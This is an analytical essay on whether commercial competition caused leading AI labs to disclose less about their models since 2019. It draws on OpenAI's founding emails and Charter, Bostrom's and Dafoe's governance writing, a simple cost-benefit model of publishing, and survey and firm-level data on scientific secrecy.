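# Did competition make AI labs publish less? The prediction and the record since GPT-4

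## What does openness mean in AI research, and how open were the leading labs before 2019?

Openness in AI research is the extent to which the organisations that build AI systems share their work with outsiders. In the mid-2010s, researchers at the leading companies published their methods and results much as university scientists do, and the companies often released software for free. Between 2016 and 2020, several writers on AI governance, the study of how institutions might steer the technology, discussed whether rivalry between developers would end this openness. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, without disclosing its architecture or training data. That decision could be read as confirming the prediction that competition would make labs less open.

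The prediction has two parts, that labs would become less open and that competition would be the reason. The first could be true without the second. A lab may hold back a paper because a rival would profit from it, but also because it fears misuse, theft or a copyright suit. And some labs under heavy competition have given their models away. Testing the prediction requires a baseline of what a lab can share and how much the leading labs shared before 2019, the year OpenAI first held back the full version of a language model, GPT-2.

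### What a lab can share

A developer makes a language model by choosing an architecture (the mathematical structure that turns an input into an output) and training it on a large body of text. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights, a very large set of numbers, to make the predictions more accurate. The finished weights are effectively the model, since anyone who has them can run it on their own machines and train it further to change its behavior.

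This process produces several things that a lab can release or withhold. The paper sets out an idea and reports how well it worked. The code may mean the training code, which an outsider could use to train the model again, or only the inference code, which runs an existing model. The lab also has the data and the training details, which are the architecture, the model's size, the amount and origin of the data, the computing power, and the settings of the training run. A paper can include all of these details or run to a hundred pages with hardly any of them, so the number of papers a lab publishes is a poor guide to how much it discloses. Whether to release the weights is a separate decision.

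A lab can also be open about what its models can do, including what they do badly or dangerously, and about what it plans to build next. This information is little direct help to someone who wants to copy a model, but governments and the public may care about it more than about the other kinds of openness.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree. As an extreme example, he imagined a lab with always-on webcams and microphones, so that outsiders could listen in on research conversations and management meetings. No leading lab was that open, so the terms "open" and "closed" are always relative.

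Bostrom's list of things to be open about consists of source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. It omits model weights, although much of the argument about openness since 2023 has been about them. The rising cost of training probably explains the difference. In 2017, a team that had the paper and the code could often train an equivalent model in days. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), so the paper and code alone are not much use to most people who want to train an equivalent model.

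Meta's Llama models show how a model can be open in some respects and closed in others. Meta lets people download the weights and supplies the code that runs them, but it does not release the training code or the training data, and its licence restricts what users may do. Llama is therefore mostly open for a start-up that wants a chatbot to adapt, but a researcher who wants to know whether the training data included the test questions has very little evidence to work with.

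A company's openness can also vary from one model to another. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models under the name gpt-oss, its first such release since GPT-2. It offered GPT-5, its flagship that year, only as a service. Other companies' software reaches GPT-5 through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on the developer's servers.

### Open weights and open source

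Companies and journalists often call any model with downloadable weights "open source". The term comes from software, where source code is the text that programmers write, and an open-source licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the program with few conditions. The term fits weights poorly because they are produced by a training run rather than written by programmers. The nearest thing to their source code is the training data and training code.

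*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a proposal for grading releases, treats it as false to call a release open when the developer provides little more than weights. Under the framework, a complete release also includes the datasets for training, validation and testing, the code for data processing, training, inference and benchmark tests, and documentation for all of these. The paper also notes that an open-data licence would suit weights better than an open-source licence, because weights are a kind of data and open-source licences suit conventional code.

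The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, has also tried to define open-source AI. Version 1.0 of its definition requires weights, code and "sufficiently detailed data information", but not the complete training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that this compromise is still contested. The paper reserves "fully open source" for releases such as OLMo, a model from the research institute Ai2, that include the training data and everything else an outsider needs to reproduce them. Specialists still disagree on terms, and the paper classes gpt-oss as "partially open" while Bengio and colleagues class it as open-weight.

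In the narrow sense, a model has open weights if anyone can download its weights, whether or not the developer also releases the data and training code. Unlike an API, which a company can quickly shut down, this is the one form of access to a model that a developer cannot take back, because other people keep the copies they have saved.

Bengio and colleagues arrange models on seven levels of access. The lowest level covers models that no outsider can use. Chat applications and APIs come next, then downloadable weights, and the highest level covers models whose weights, data and code anyone may use without restriction. The scale measures access to a model, not how much its developer publishes about it. A developer could fully describe a model that no outsider can use, or release weights while saying almost nothing about how it made them. Most releases come with some description, but *Openness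 in AI and downstream governance* (2025) finds that the technical papers and model cards (short fact sheets) that accompany new models are typically not enough for anyone to replicate them.

### What the labs published in 2017 and 2018

Bostrom judged that most leading developers of the time worked with a high but not maximal degree of openness. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, the Chinese search company, regularly presented their latest work at technical conferences and posted it on preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. They sometimes released the source code too. All four companies had also released free software platforms for building machine-learning systems. Ideas also spread when staff and interns moved between employers. OpenAI, then very new, had the word "open" in its name.

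The best-known paper of those years, *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) did the work almost entirely at Google, and they held back very little. They described the network layer by layer, with equations, and named the training data, two standard translation sets with about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and 36 million English–French ones. They reported training two sizes of the model, with 65 million and 213 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, for 12 hours and three and a half days respectively. They gave the formula for the learning rate and an estimate of the total computation, about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations for the larger model. They also reported changes that made no difference,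 such as another way of encoding word order, so other labs didn't have to test them. The paper closes with a link to the code.

Rival labs made use of this openness. OpenAI built its first GPT model, in 2018, on the Transformer, and for a few months it held the best published results on many tests of language understanding. Google then overtook it with BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, could match the smaller of their two models to GPT's size for comparison, at 110 million parameters, only because that size was public. The larger BERT, with 340 million parameters, scored 80.5 on GLUE, a widely used set of language tests, against GPT's 72.8. The paper gives the number of layers, the training method, including the share of words the model had to guess (15%), and the sources of the text: 800 million words from the BooksCorpus collection and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia.

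On 2 November 2018, Google announced the free release of BERT's source code and trained weights. Devlin and Chang (2018) wrote in *Open Sourcing BERT* that anyone could now build a state-of-the-art question-answering system in about half an hour on one of Google's cloud chips, or in a few hours on a single graphics processor. The release also included code to train BERT from scratch, which cost about $500 in rented computing for the smaller model.

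Google and OpenAI were already competing in 2018, for benchmark records if not yet for many customers, and Google still released the model that had put it ahead. If competition did make the labs less open later, having a competitor cannot have been enough by itself. It probably also depended on what the competitors stood to win.

BERT was not completely open either. Google did not release the processed text it trained BERT on, and the researchers who collected BooksCorpus, which was part of that text, no longer offered it for download. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) found little to no documentation of what BooksCorpus was for or what it contained, although both Google and OpenAI had trained well-known models on it. Google also left out the code that built BERT's vocabulary, because it depended on internal libraries. An outsider in late 2018 could run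 BERT, alter it and train something very like it, but could not repeat the original training run exactly.

These two papers are also limited evidence of how open the field was, since people remember the Transformer and BERT because Google published them, and whatever a company kept to itself in 2017 has left little trace. Bostrom remarked that many other companies were more secretive or proprietary, particularly those whose AI work was closer to applications. He named none of them and gave no figures, so this is one informed observer's impression. If he was right, some of the later secrecy at OpenAI and Google's research groups, which came to turn their models into products, may be what application-oriented firms had practised all along.

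Labs today should be compared with the years before 2019, when the best-known research groups usually published their methods in detail and released code fairly often. They released weights for some models, but even then they released data inconsistently.

### Structural risk and race dynamics

Structural risk comes from the incentives and environment in which people build AI, rather than from one actor's malice or one system's failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued for the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) because the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents covers only the last step in a chain of causes. They use the First World War as an example. On one prominent reading, interlocking railway timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. As a rough test, a risk is structural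 if putting a more careful person in the same position would leave the danger about the same.

Race dynamics, one source of structural risk, are the pressure on rival developers to move faster or accept more risk than they would without rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off emergency braking, partly for fear that an oversensitive system would compare badly with competitors' cars and partly to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Bostrom considered a race to build superintelligent AI and worried that openness could make it closer. Ordinary competition need not turn into a race. Two firms can compete for customers for years without skipping a safety test or withholding a paper, so showing that a lab had rivals does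 not show that they changed what it published.

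## Who predicted that labs would publish less, and what did they say?

The prediction that AI labs would publish less because of competition is hard to find in writing from 2016 to 2019. OpenAI's leaders expected to publish less, but they gave safety as the reason. Academic writers worried about competition, but mostly because they thought it would lead companies to cut corners on safety. The prediction that people now test against GPT-4 combines these two ideas.

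These writers also made different kinds of statements. Some made unconditional forecasts. Others made conditional ones, which can be sound even if the condition is never met. Others recommended a course of action, and a recommendation isn't wrong just because nobody follows it.

### OpenAI's founders expected to become less open

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, an acquaintance wrote to Elon Musk, one of its founders, warning that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within the hour. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains his full reply, along with other correspondence released through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's own posts.

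Sutskever was thinking about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities increase very quickly. He argued that if this happened, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, a lab that open-sourced everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. So as OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

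This is a forecast about one lab, and it gives danger as the cause. Rivals are relevant only to the clause about recruitment. Researchers like to publish, so competition for staff was one of OpenAI's reasons to be open in 2016. OpenAI was hiring against Google and DeepMind, the London lab that Google owned. On the day OpenAI launched, Sam Altman, another founder, told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. Two months later Musk wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

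OpenAI's founders also raised the idea of withholding work at other times. In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman proposed an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source. That November he suggested bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. In March 2016 a fact checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Greg Brockman, also a founder, drafted an answer saying that giving it away was best in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He was willing to tell a magazine this, so the intention was hardly a secret.

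Sutskever's email became public in March 2024, after Musk sued OpenAI. His complaint, quoted in Fortune (2024), called OpenAI "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI (2024) responded with a post that used the email to show that Musk had known all along. In making that argument, OpenAI quoted a passage that leaves out the reasoning about a hard takeoff and stops just before the clause about recruitment. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* focused on that clause and concluded that openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic".

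"Mostly" is too strong. Recruitment was clearly one motive, but Musk had also argued in public that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, and Brockman made a similar case to *Wired*. Much of this correspondence is public only because of a lawsuit, in which each side had reason to pick the emails that helped it.

### The Charter and the competitive argument

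In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles for its work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

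OpenAI's public forecast is the clearest of the period. OpenAI said it would publish less, gave a reason, and named the kinds of research it would continue to share. The reason is vaguer than it looks, though, because "security" could mean keeping dangerous tools away from criminals, protecting national security, or protecting the lab's work from thieves, possibly including some working for a rival.

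OpenAI also discussed competition in the Charter, but did not connect competition to how much it would publish. It was worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

Andrej Karpathy had made that connection two months earlier, in private. He had been one of OpenAI's first researchers and by then worked on AI at Musk's car company, Tesla. On 31 January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. A lab that could not compete but kept doing its research in the open, he added, might be helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale. Musk forwarded the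 email to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right".

This is the purest version in these emails of the competitive argument that if you publish, a richer rival will get more out of your result than you will. But Karpathy used it to argue that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla for the money, and he neither recommended secrecy nor predicted it. An hour earlier, Brockman had written to Musk with nearly the opposite idea, that OpenAI should provide a public good to researchers and keep other labs "honest and open via leading by example". So OpenAI's leaders had heard the competitive argument for publishing less before they published the Charter, which gives a different reason. The competitive argument may not have persuaded them, or it may not be the sort of argument a nonprofit puts in its charter.

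### The reverse effect: openness and closer races

The academic paper that dealt with openness most directly, by Bostrom, is mainly about how openness affects competition, while the prediction is about how competition affects openness. Bostrom focused on the last stages of a race to build superintelligent AI. He argued that if every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front and the leader will have a smaller lead.

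He thought this was dangerous for two reasons. First, a developer with a small lead can't pause. Suppose a team has a working AI and needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. If it takes the six months, it may lose the lead to someone less careful. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to. Second, a developer with a small lead can't accept a handicap. If the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, only a developer that is far ahead can use it and stay in front.

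He also saw arguments for openness. A closer race makes it less likely that a small group ends up with all the benefits of AI, and openness lets outsiders look for safety problems that insiders have talked themselves out of seeing. Openness about safety techniques seemed clearly good to him, openness about goals was generally welcome, and openness about code and science depended on the timing. He called his conclusions tentative.

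All of this is a conditional claim with some cautious advice, not a forecast that labs will publish less. It can still lead to that, because a lab that accepts Bostrom's argument and believes it is in the lead has a reason to keep its methods secret, so that it will have time to be careful later. Sutskever's email comes close to this reasoning. Such a lab would be acting for the sake of safety but out of fear of its competitors, so whether to count its motive as "safety" or "competition" is partly a matter of taste.

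He described two possibilities for whether openness would last. A project could start open and switch to a closed policy at the right moment. Early openness would then have little downside, since whatever the project released would have spread by the critical stage anyway. But a lab that can close whenever it likes hasn't really committed itself to sharing anything. Alternatively, openness might become hard to reverse, either because it became a norm among researchers or because developers made promises they couldn't easily back out of. In that case, openness today would make it more likely that advanced AI is freely available too. He didn't say which possibility was more likely, so someone writing in 2017 could have cited him for either.

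### What governance writers said about states and safety

Allan Dafoe, a governance researcher at Oxford, came closer to the prediction in 2018. He said that scientists did basic AI research in the open because they wanted recognition and science has a strong ethos of openness, and that what secrecy there was mostly concerned applications of existing techniques. He thought this could plausibly change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous or as a strategic asset, military or economic. A state might then try to take control of AI research, close it off and treat it as a matter of national security.

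In that scenario the government closes the research, and the companies might well object. But Dafoe also wrote about technology races in general, which he described as situations with large gains from being ahead of others. He listed transparency, along with safety and accountability, among the things that racers have strong incentives to sacrifice. This may be the closest that academic writing of the time came to the later prediction, but the claim is conditional, transparency is one word in a list, and the surrounding passage is about caution before deploying powerful systems. Dafoe also asked whether a leading team could keep its lead by closing off its research, and to what extent companies were holding AI innovations as trade secrets, but he left both questions for others to study.

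In his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the investor Ian Hogarth predicted outright that rapid progress in machine learning would create a new kind of geopolitics. Governments would be forced to act, key countries would enter an accelerated arms race, and states would protect their national champions. This central prediction was about how states would behave, so it could come true even if labs kept publishing. One could infer that a protected champion would be discouraged from giving its methods to foreigners, but that would be a further step.

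The term "structural," as applied to this prediction, comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, whose essay makes no forecast about publication. They mention publishing once, under misuse rather than structure, when they note that such worries had started conversations about prepublication review, in which someone checks research for dangers before it comes out. A structural analysis could explain either a fall or a rise in publication. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary on their idea, gives an example in which structure leads to too much publication, listing reputational incentives and publication requirements among the pressures that could spread models which other people then misuse.

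*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all at OpenAI, gave the most detailed treatment of competition. It considered companies in a race where coming first is worth more than coming second. Each company can improve its chances by spending less on safety and moving faster, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. If they all do, they end up in about the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. Everyone would be better off if all the companies held back, but no company wants to hold back alone.

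They wrote about investment in safety and said that, "instead of offering predictions," they were analysing pessimistic scenarios in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. They conceded that such an advantage might not exist, since latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research. They briefly mentioned secrecy as one way for a first mover to keep its advantage, which is part of the incentive argument for publishing less. They recommended that companies open more of their development to appropriate oversight, partly because rivals can more easily trust a company that is transparent about its intentions.

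Askell and colleagues count willingness to delay a risky release as part of responsible development, which they argue competition discourages. If they are right, rivalry should make labs quicker to release products, but it could also make them slower to publish papers. Treating both as "openness" would obscure that possible difference.

### How much of the prediction came later

OpenAI predicted that it would publish less for reasons of safety and security. Dafoe, in a short remark about transparency, and Karpathy, in a private email, expressed the idea that competition works against openness. Later readers combined these ideas into a broader prediction that most leading labs would publish less as rivalry grew. Bostrom's remark about secrecy at application-oriented companies suggests that they would stop sharing valuable knowledge first, but he did not make that prediction himself.

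I don't think this makes the prediction a bad one. 

Combining a stated intention with a plausible mechanism is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but it means nobody from 2016 to 2019 deserves full credit if the hypothesis turns out to be right. It also risks hindsight bias, because anyone who knows about GPT-4 can pick out the sentences that fit from the old texts and ignore the ones about lock-in.

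Competition also poorly explains the first well-known case of an AI research group withholding findings. Axios reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley had become the first to stop openly publishing all of its findings. MIRI worried that open publication could speed up progress towards an unchecked superintelligent machine. It sold no AI products, so it had no market share to defend.

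### A prediction or a plan?

Sutskever and Brockman had a great deal of influence over what OpenAI published, so when they wrote that it would become less open, they were partly predicting and partly announcing what they meant to do. If OpenAI then published less, that mainly shows that it followed its founders' intentions. It is weak evidence for any general theory of how competition affects labs, and we can learn very little from it about Google or Meta, where other people made the decisions.

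The dates of these statements still make them useful as evidence about motive. OpenAI's founders were discussing limits on openness in 2015 and 2016, years before the company had a commercial language model to protect. Commercial rivalry over such models therefore can't fully explain OpenAI's later secrecy, though it could explain much of it. Sutskever's condition for becoming less open was getting "closer to building AI", which is vague enough that pressure from rivals could have determined when OpenAI did so and how far it went.

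The private email is also better evidence of sincerity than the public Charter. Sutskever was writing to three colleagues and had no obvious reason to invent a safety argument for them, especially as he was frank about recruitment in the same paragraph. So the safety reason was probably genuine in 2016. The email doesn't show whether it was still the main reason in 2023, when OpenAI had paying customers and serious rivals.

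Public statements deserve more suspicion. Bostrom remarked in a footnote that most groups will probably see themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-oriented, whether or not they are, and that this makes it easy to rationalise. He was discussing whether an unusually careful group should worry about letting in less careful outsiders, but his remark also applies to labs explaining their secrecy. A lab with a commercial reason for secrecy will usually have a safety reason available too, and its managers may honestly believe it. OpenAI announced in its 2018 Charter that it expected to publish less, which also made it easier to do so later, since it could say it had given fair warning. We therefore can't tell from the Charter why OpenAI began publishing less, though this doesn't prove bad faith.

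### Five claims to test

Testing the prediction against the record means splitting it into claims that can fail separately.

1. Publication falls. Leading labs now disclose less about their best models than the best-known research groups did before 2019. Counting papers won't settle it, and Brockman told Musk in 2018 that OpenAI didn't encourage paper writing anyway. Technical reports on current flagship models that were as complete as Google's papers on the Transformer and BERT would count against this claim.

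2. Publication falls because of competition. Having a rival is not enough, as the release of BERT showed. It would count against the claim if labs closed when they had little to gain commercially, as MIRI did, or if they mostly withheld what would help an attacker and went on publishing what would help a competitor. Records from the time showing that lawyers or security staff drove the decisions would count against it too.

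3. Publication falls at most frontier labs, meaning the developers whose best models are among the most capable at the time. If half of them or more kept publishing their methods in detail under the same competitive pressure, the claim would fail. OpenAI on its own counts for little here, since it had announced its intentions in advance.

4. Commercially valuable knowledge closes first. Labs should hide their training methods and data before they hide their safety research. Unfortunately OpenAI expected much the same pattern for safety reasons, so a lab that publishes safety work and little else fits both explanations. The better test is knowledge that is valuable but fairly harmless, such as how to make a chatbot cheaper to run, compared with knowledge that is dangerous but hard to sell. If labs published the valuable kind and withheld the dangerous kind, that would count against the claim.

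5. Closing deepens as rivalry grows. It would count against this if openness held steady or rose while the number of close rivals and the money at stake increased, or if the largest drop came before there was much rivalry. A steady decline would be less informative than it sounds, because models became more capable, and potentially more dangerous, over the same years. Comparing labs that faced different amounts of competition at the same date would tell us more, as would looking at what a lab did just after a serious rival appeared.

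## Why would competition make a lab publish less, and when would it not?

Suppose a lab finds a cheaper way to train language models and must decide whether to publish it. Its managers care only about the lab's income and standing. Competition affects both what the lab would gain by publishing and what it would lose, so it doesn't always favour secrecy.

### What a lab gains and loses by publishing

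Bostrom gave several reasons why a selfish firm might still do its research in the open. Hiring was an important one in AI, and Sutskever also had it in mind in his 2016 email. Papers let researchers show their peers and future employers how good they are, and Bostrom thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers. A lab that forbids publishing has to pay more for the same people or hire others. We can call the value of this hiring benefit R, for recruitment and reputation.

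A firm may also benefit from publishing if it owns a complementary asset, something that gains value when a related product is free (benefit C). Bostrom's example was a mining company that invents a way to reach previously unreachable ore. It still profits from its own ore even if every other mining company copies the technique. A software firm can give away a program and sell technical support for it. In AI, a company that rents out computing power might gain if a free method led more people to train models.

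The main thing a lab loses by publishing is lead time. It keeps some of its lead, because rivals need time to get a method working even when they have the paper. If a lab could have kept a method to itself for seven months, and a rival needs three months to copy it from the paper, publishing shortens the lab's lead by four months. L is the number of months lost, and V is the value of each month. A month's lead might bring in extra customers, allow higher prices or help the lab raise money.

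Secrecy is also worth less if a rival would soon have found the method anyway. Call the chance of that p. The expected cost of publishing is then (1 − p) × V × L, and the lab should publish if

R + C > (1 − p) × V × L.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab values a paper's effect on hiring and reputation at $20 million and has no complementary asset. The lab thinks there is an even chance that rivals would find the method without the paper. If they wouldn't, publishing would shorten its lead by four months. If a month's lead is worth $2 million, the expected cost of publishing is 0.5 × 4 × $2 million, or $4 million, so the lab publishes. If a month's lead is worth $200 million, the expected cost is $400 million, so the lab withholds the paper.

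The lab's managers could hold the same opinion of open science in both cases. They stop publishing once a month's lead is worth more than $10 million. At $200 million a month, they would publish only if they were at least 97.5% sure that rivals would find the method anyway, or if the paper would shorten their lead by less than about six days.

A follower that publishes mostly gives up its edge over other followers, because the leader probably has something as good already. Say this edge lasts one month and is worth $60 million, and the expected cost of publishing is $30 million. That is more than the $20 million gain from recruitment and reputation, so a follower that only sells access to its model doesn't publish either. If it also owns a cloud business that would gain $100 million from publication, it publishes. The leader would not publish even with the same cloud business.

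| Illustrative lab (chance p = 0.5 throughout) | R + C | V per month | L | Expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab in a small market | $20M | $2M | 4 months | $4M | Publish |
| Leader in a large market | $20M | $200M | 4 months | $400M | Withhold |
| Leader with a complementary asset | $120M | $200M | 4 months | $400M | Withhold |
| Follower without a complementary asset | $20M | $60M | 1 month | $30M | Withhold |
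| Follower with a complementary asset | $120M | $60M | 1 month | $30M | Publish |

If this model is right, competition should produce closed leaders and a mix of open and closed followers. The open followers should mostly be firms that make their money from something other than selling the model.

For competition to make a lab publish less, the lab must also have both capable rivals and a valuable market. If no other lab has the staff and computing power to use a method, publishing it gives up almost none of the lab's lead, however large the market. If rivals are capable but there is little to sell, the lab loses little when they catch up. That was probably Google's situation when it released BERT.

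### When competition favours openness

More competition can make secrecy less worthwhile. If ten good labs are working on the same problem, one of them will probably find the solution soon whatever the others publish. In the example of the leader, raising the chance of rediscovery from 50% to 90% cuts the cost of publishing from $400 million to $80 million. The leader would still keep the result secret, but it would publish if the market were somewhat smaller or its complementary asset were larger. A lab with one close rival may therefore have more reason to keep its results secret than a lab with ten, if a month's lead is worth the same to both.

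Competition for staff also increases the benefit of publishing, because a researcher who can't publish at one lab can move to another that allows it. But this incentive lasts only while some attractive employer still allows publishing. As more leading labs stop publishing their methods, a lab that joins them loses fewer recruits, so each remaining lab has less reason to keep publishing. The field could then stop publishing methods quite suddenly, and the last labs to stop might be responding to the other labs' decisions as much as to their customers.

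A lab can also decide piece by piece what to publish. A high test score impresses customers and recruits but gives rivals little help in matching it, whereas a full account of the training data may save them months. Competition should therefore lead a lab to keep announcing its results but cut the details from its papers. A lab can also publish a method late, once rivals have worked it out for themselves. By then it has no lead left to protect and can still gain some reputation, so many methods should come out after a delay instead of staying secret forever.

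The inequality leaves out misuse, lawsuits and any sense of duty to science. Outsiders also can't observe most of its terms, so they could explain almost any decision by choosing numbers that fit. It is more useful for comparisons, such as between a lab that has a large complementary asset and one that doesn't.

### Why scientists share and companies might not

Academic scientists compete hard and still publish. The sociologist Robert Merton called their practice of treating findings as common property the "communist norm". *Openness Norms in AGI Development*, a forum post, applies two models of this norm to AI, one by Heesen and one by Strevens. Both assume that scientists are selfish and want credit for being first. As evidence of the norm, the post cites a survey of nearly 2,000 geneticists, 91% of whom agreed that one should share all of one's relevant data.

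In Heesen's model, scientists race through a project with several stages, each yielding a publishable result. A scientist who finishes a stage can publish at once and collect the credit, or keep the result and use it as a head start on the next stage. Waiting is risky because someone else may finish the same stage and publish first. Heesen proved that these scientists share every result as soon as they have it if the credit for each stage is proportional to its difficulty, or if earlier stages earn more credit relative to their difficulty.

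An example, again with invented numbers, shows why the condition matters. Two equally fast teams face two equally difficult stages, and at any moment either is equally likely to finish its current stage next. Team A has just finished the first stage. Suppose each stage is worth 1 point of credit.

If A publishes, it gets 1 point immediately. Both teams then start the second stage from the same position, and A earns another half point there on average, for a total of 1.5.

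If A keeps quiet, it works on the second stage while B is still on the first. Half the time, A finishes next and collects 2 points. The other half of the time, B finishes the first stage and publishes, so A loses the point for that stage and has an even chance at the last one. A averages 1.25 points this way, which is less than it would get by publishing.

If the final stage is now worth 10 points, A averages 6 points by publishing and 8 by keeping quiet. In this example, A prefers to keep quiet whenever the final stage is worth more than twice as much as the first.

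*Openness Norms in AGI Development* argues that AI is likely to break Heesen's condition. If one final insight produced a great leap in intelligence, the team that had it would take most of the value, even if the last step was no harder than the others. According to the post, gradual progress would probably have much the same result, because the value would still be concentrated towards the end. The post concludes that AI developers won't share by default.

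This argument depends on a race to AGI having something like a finish line, and the present market doesn't obviously have one. Labs earn money from each generation of models, which looks more like being paid by the stage. Perhaps more importantly, Heesen's scientists can collect their reward only by publishing, whereas a company can sell access to a model without telling anyone how it works. A lab that fears being beaten then has a reason to launch quickly, but it can leave the method out of the paper. Competition could therefore end sharing even without a winner-take-all prize.

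Strevens's model treats sharing as a contract between research groups. Each group has some chance of ever making a discovery, and some chance of making it first if its rival would make it too. Suppose sharing puts both groups three months further ahead in their work. The group that would have come first still does, but both are more likely to make the discovery at all. Selfish groups should therefore agree to share everything. They need an agreement because each group would do even better if its rival shared and it didn't.

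The result fails if sharing helps one group more than another, which seems likely when a leader and a follower exchange methods. The groups could avoid this problem by signing before they know who will lead, but the forum post argues that this is somewhat implausible for AI, because people who run successful groups tend to think they are more likely than average to succeed. A founder who expects to win will think that a promise to share everything mainly helps competitors.

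The post suggests that a narrower contract, to share all safety-relevant information, is more promising. Knowing how to test a model for dangerous behavior probably won't change which lab wins, and every lab has some interest in avoiding a disaster. But some safety techniques also make a model more useful, and a lab would be tempted to keep those to itself. The post therefore suggests that labs make public commitments that others could hold them to.

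### Secrecy among scientists and companies

Data from other fields can show whether people become more secretive when they have more to lose to a rival. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) compares surveys from 1966 and 1998 of American academics in mathematics, physics and experimental biology. Both surveys measured how safe the scientists felt discussing their current research with others doing similar work, and how much they worried that someone else would publish the same result first.

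The share of the scientists who did not feel safe talking to everyone in their area rose from 49% in 1966 to 72% in 1998. The largest rise was in experimental biology, from 55% to 87%. The share who worried about losing a race to publish also rose, from 64% to 74% overall and from 63% to 81% among the biologists.

Hong and Walsh then used the 1998 survey to compare the effects of scientific competition and commercial ties. Worry about being beaten explained more of the variation in secrecy than any other predictor. Its odds ratio was 2.2, so greater worry went with roughly double the odds of being more secretive. Industry funding had a higher odds ratio, 6.4, but explained less of the variation. Scientists who worked with industry researchers were less secretive, with an odds ratio of 0.2, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. Patenting had no clear effect across the three fields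 together.

These figures support a link between competition and secrecy, but they don't establish that competition causes secrecy. A scientist with an unusually valuable idea may be both more worried about losing it and less willing to talk about it. The survey is also about conversation before publication, and nearly all of these scientists meant to publish eventually, which they had to do to get credit.

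Competition can also affect publication itself, mostly by delaying it. Hong and Walsh cite a 1997 study in which almost 20% of life scientists had delayed publication by more than six months. The most common reason was concern over patents, followed closely by scientific priority. They also cite a finding that 58% of sponsored research agreements allowed information to be deleted from papers before submission.

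Scientists have also long known how to claim a result without giving it away. Galileo announced one of his observations of Saturn as an anagram, which let him prove he was first without telling his rivals what he had seen. A lab that publishes a model's test scores but withholds the training method gets a similar advantage, and unlike Galileo, it never has to reveal what it withheld.

Companies are a closer comparison to AI labs. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) studied about 800,000 papers that American companies published between 1980 and 2015. They found that firms produced more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. They measured use by which patents cited which papers, and gave more weight to a citation from another company if the two companies sold similar products.

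A 2020 manuscript of the paper covers 3,807 listed manufacturing firms. Arora and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time, controlling for its research spending and patents. Their estimates imply that when rivals' citations to a firm's papers doubled, the firm published about 5% fewer papers two years later.

A simple comparison could understate the effect, because a promising new field attracts a firm and its rivals at the same time. Arora and colleagues therefore used research tax credits, which made it cheaper for rivals to invent without making the science more promising. With this method, they found that a doubling of rivals' citations was associated with about 10% fewer papers from the firm, but they don't claim to have shown causation.

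Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto (PARC) was one of the most innovative corporate labs of the 1970s, and its discoveries frequently spilled over to companies such as Apple and Microsoft. Arora and colleagues note that Xerox still made a good deal of money from the inventions closest to its main business, such as the laser printer, and recouped its investment for a time, although people often blame the spillovers for PARC's eventual demise. Xerox's business selling copiers and printers was the complementary asset that helped it profit from those inventions.

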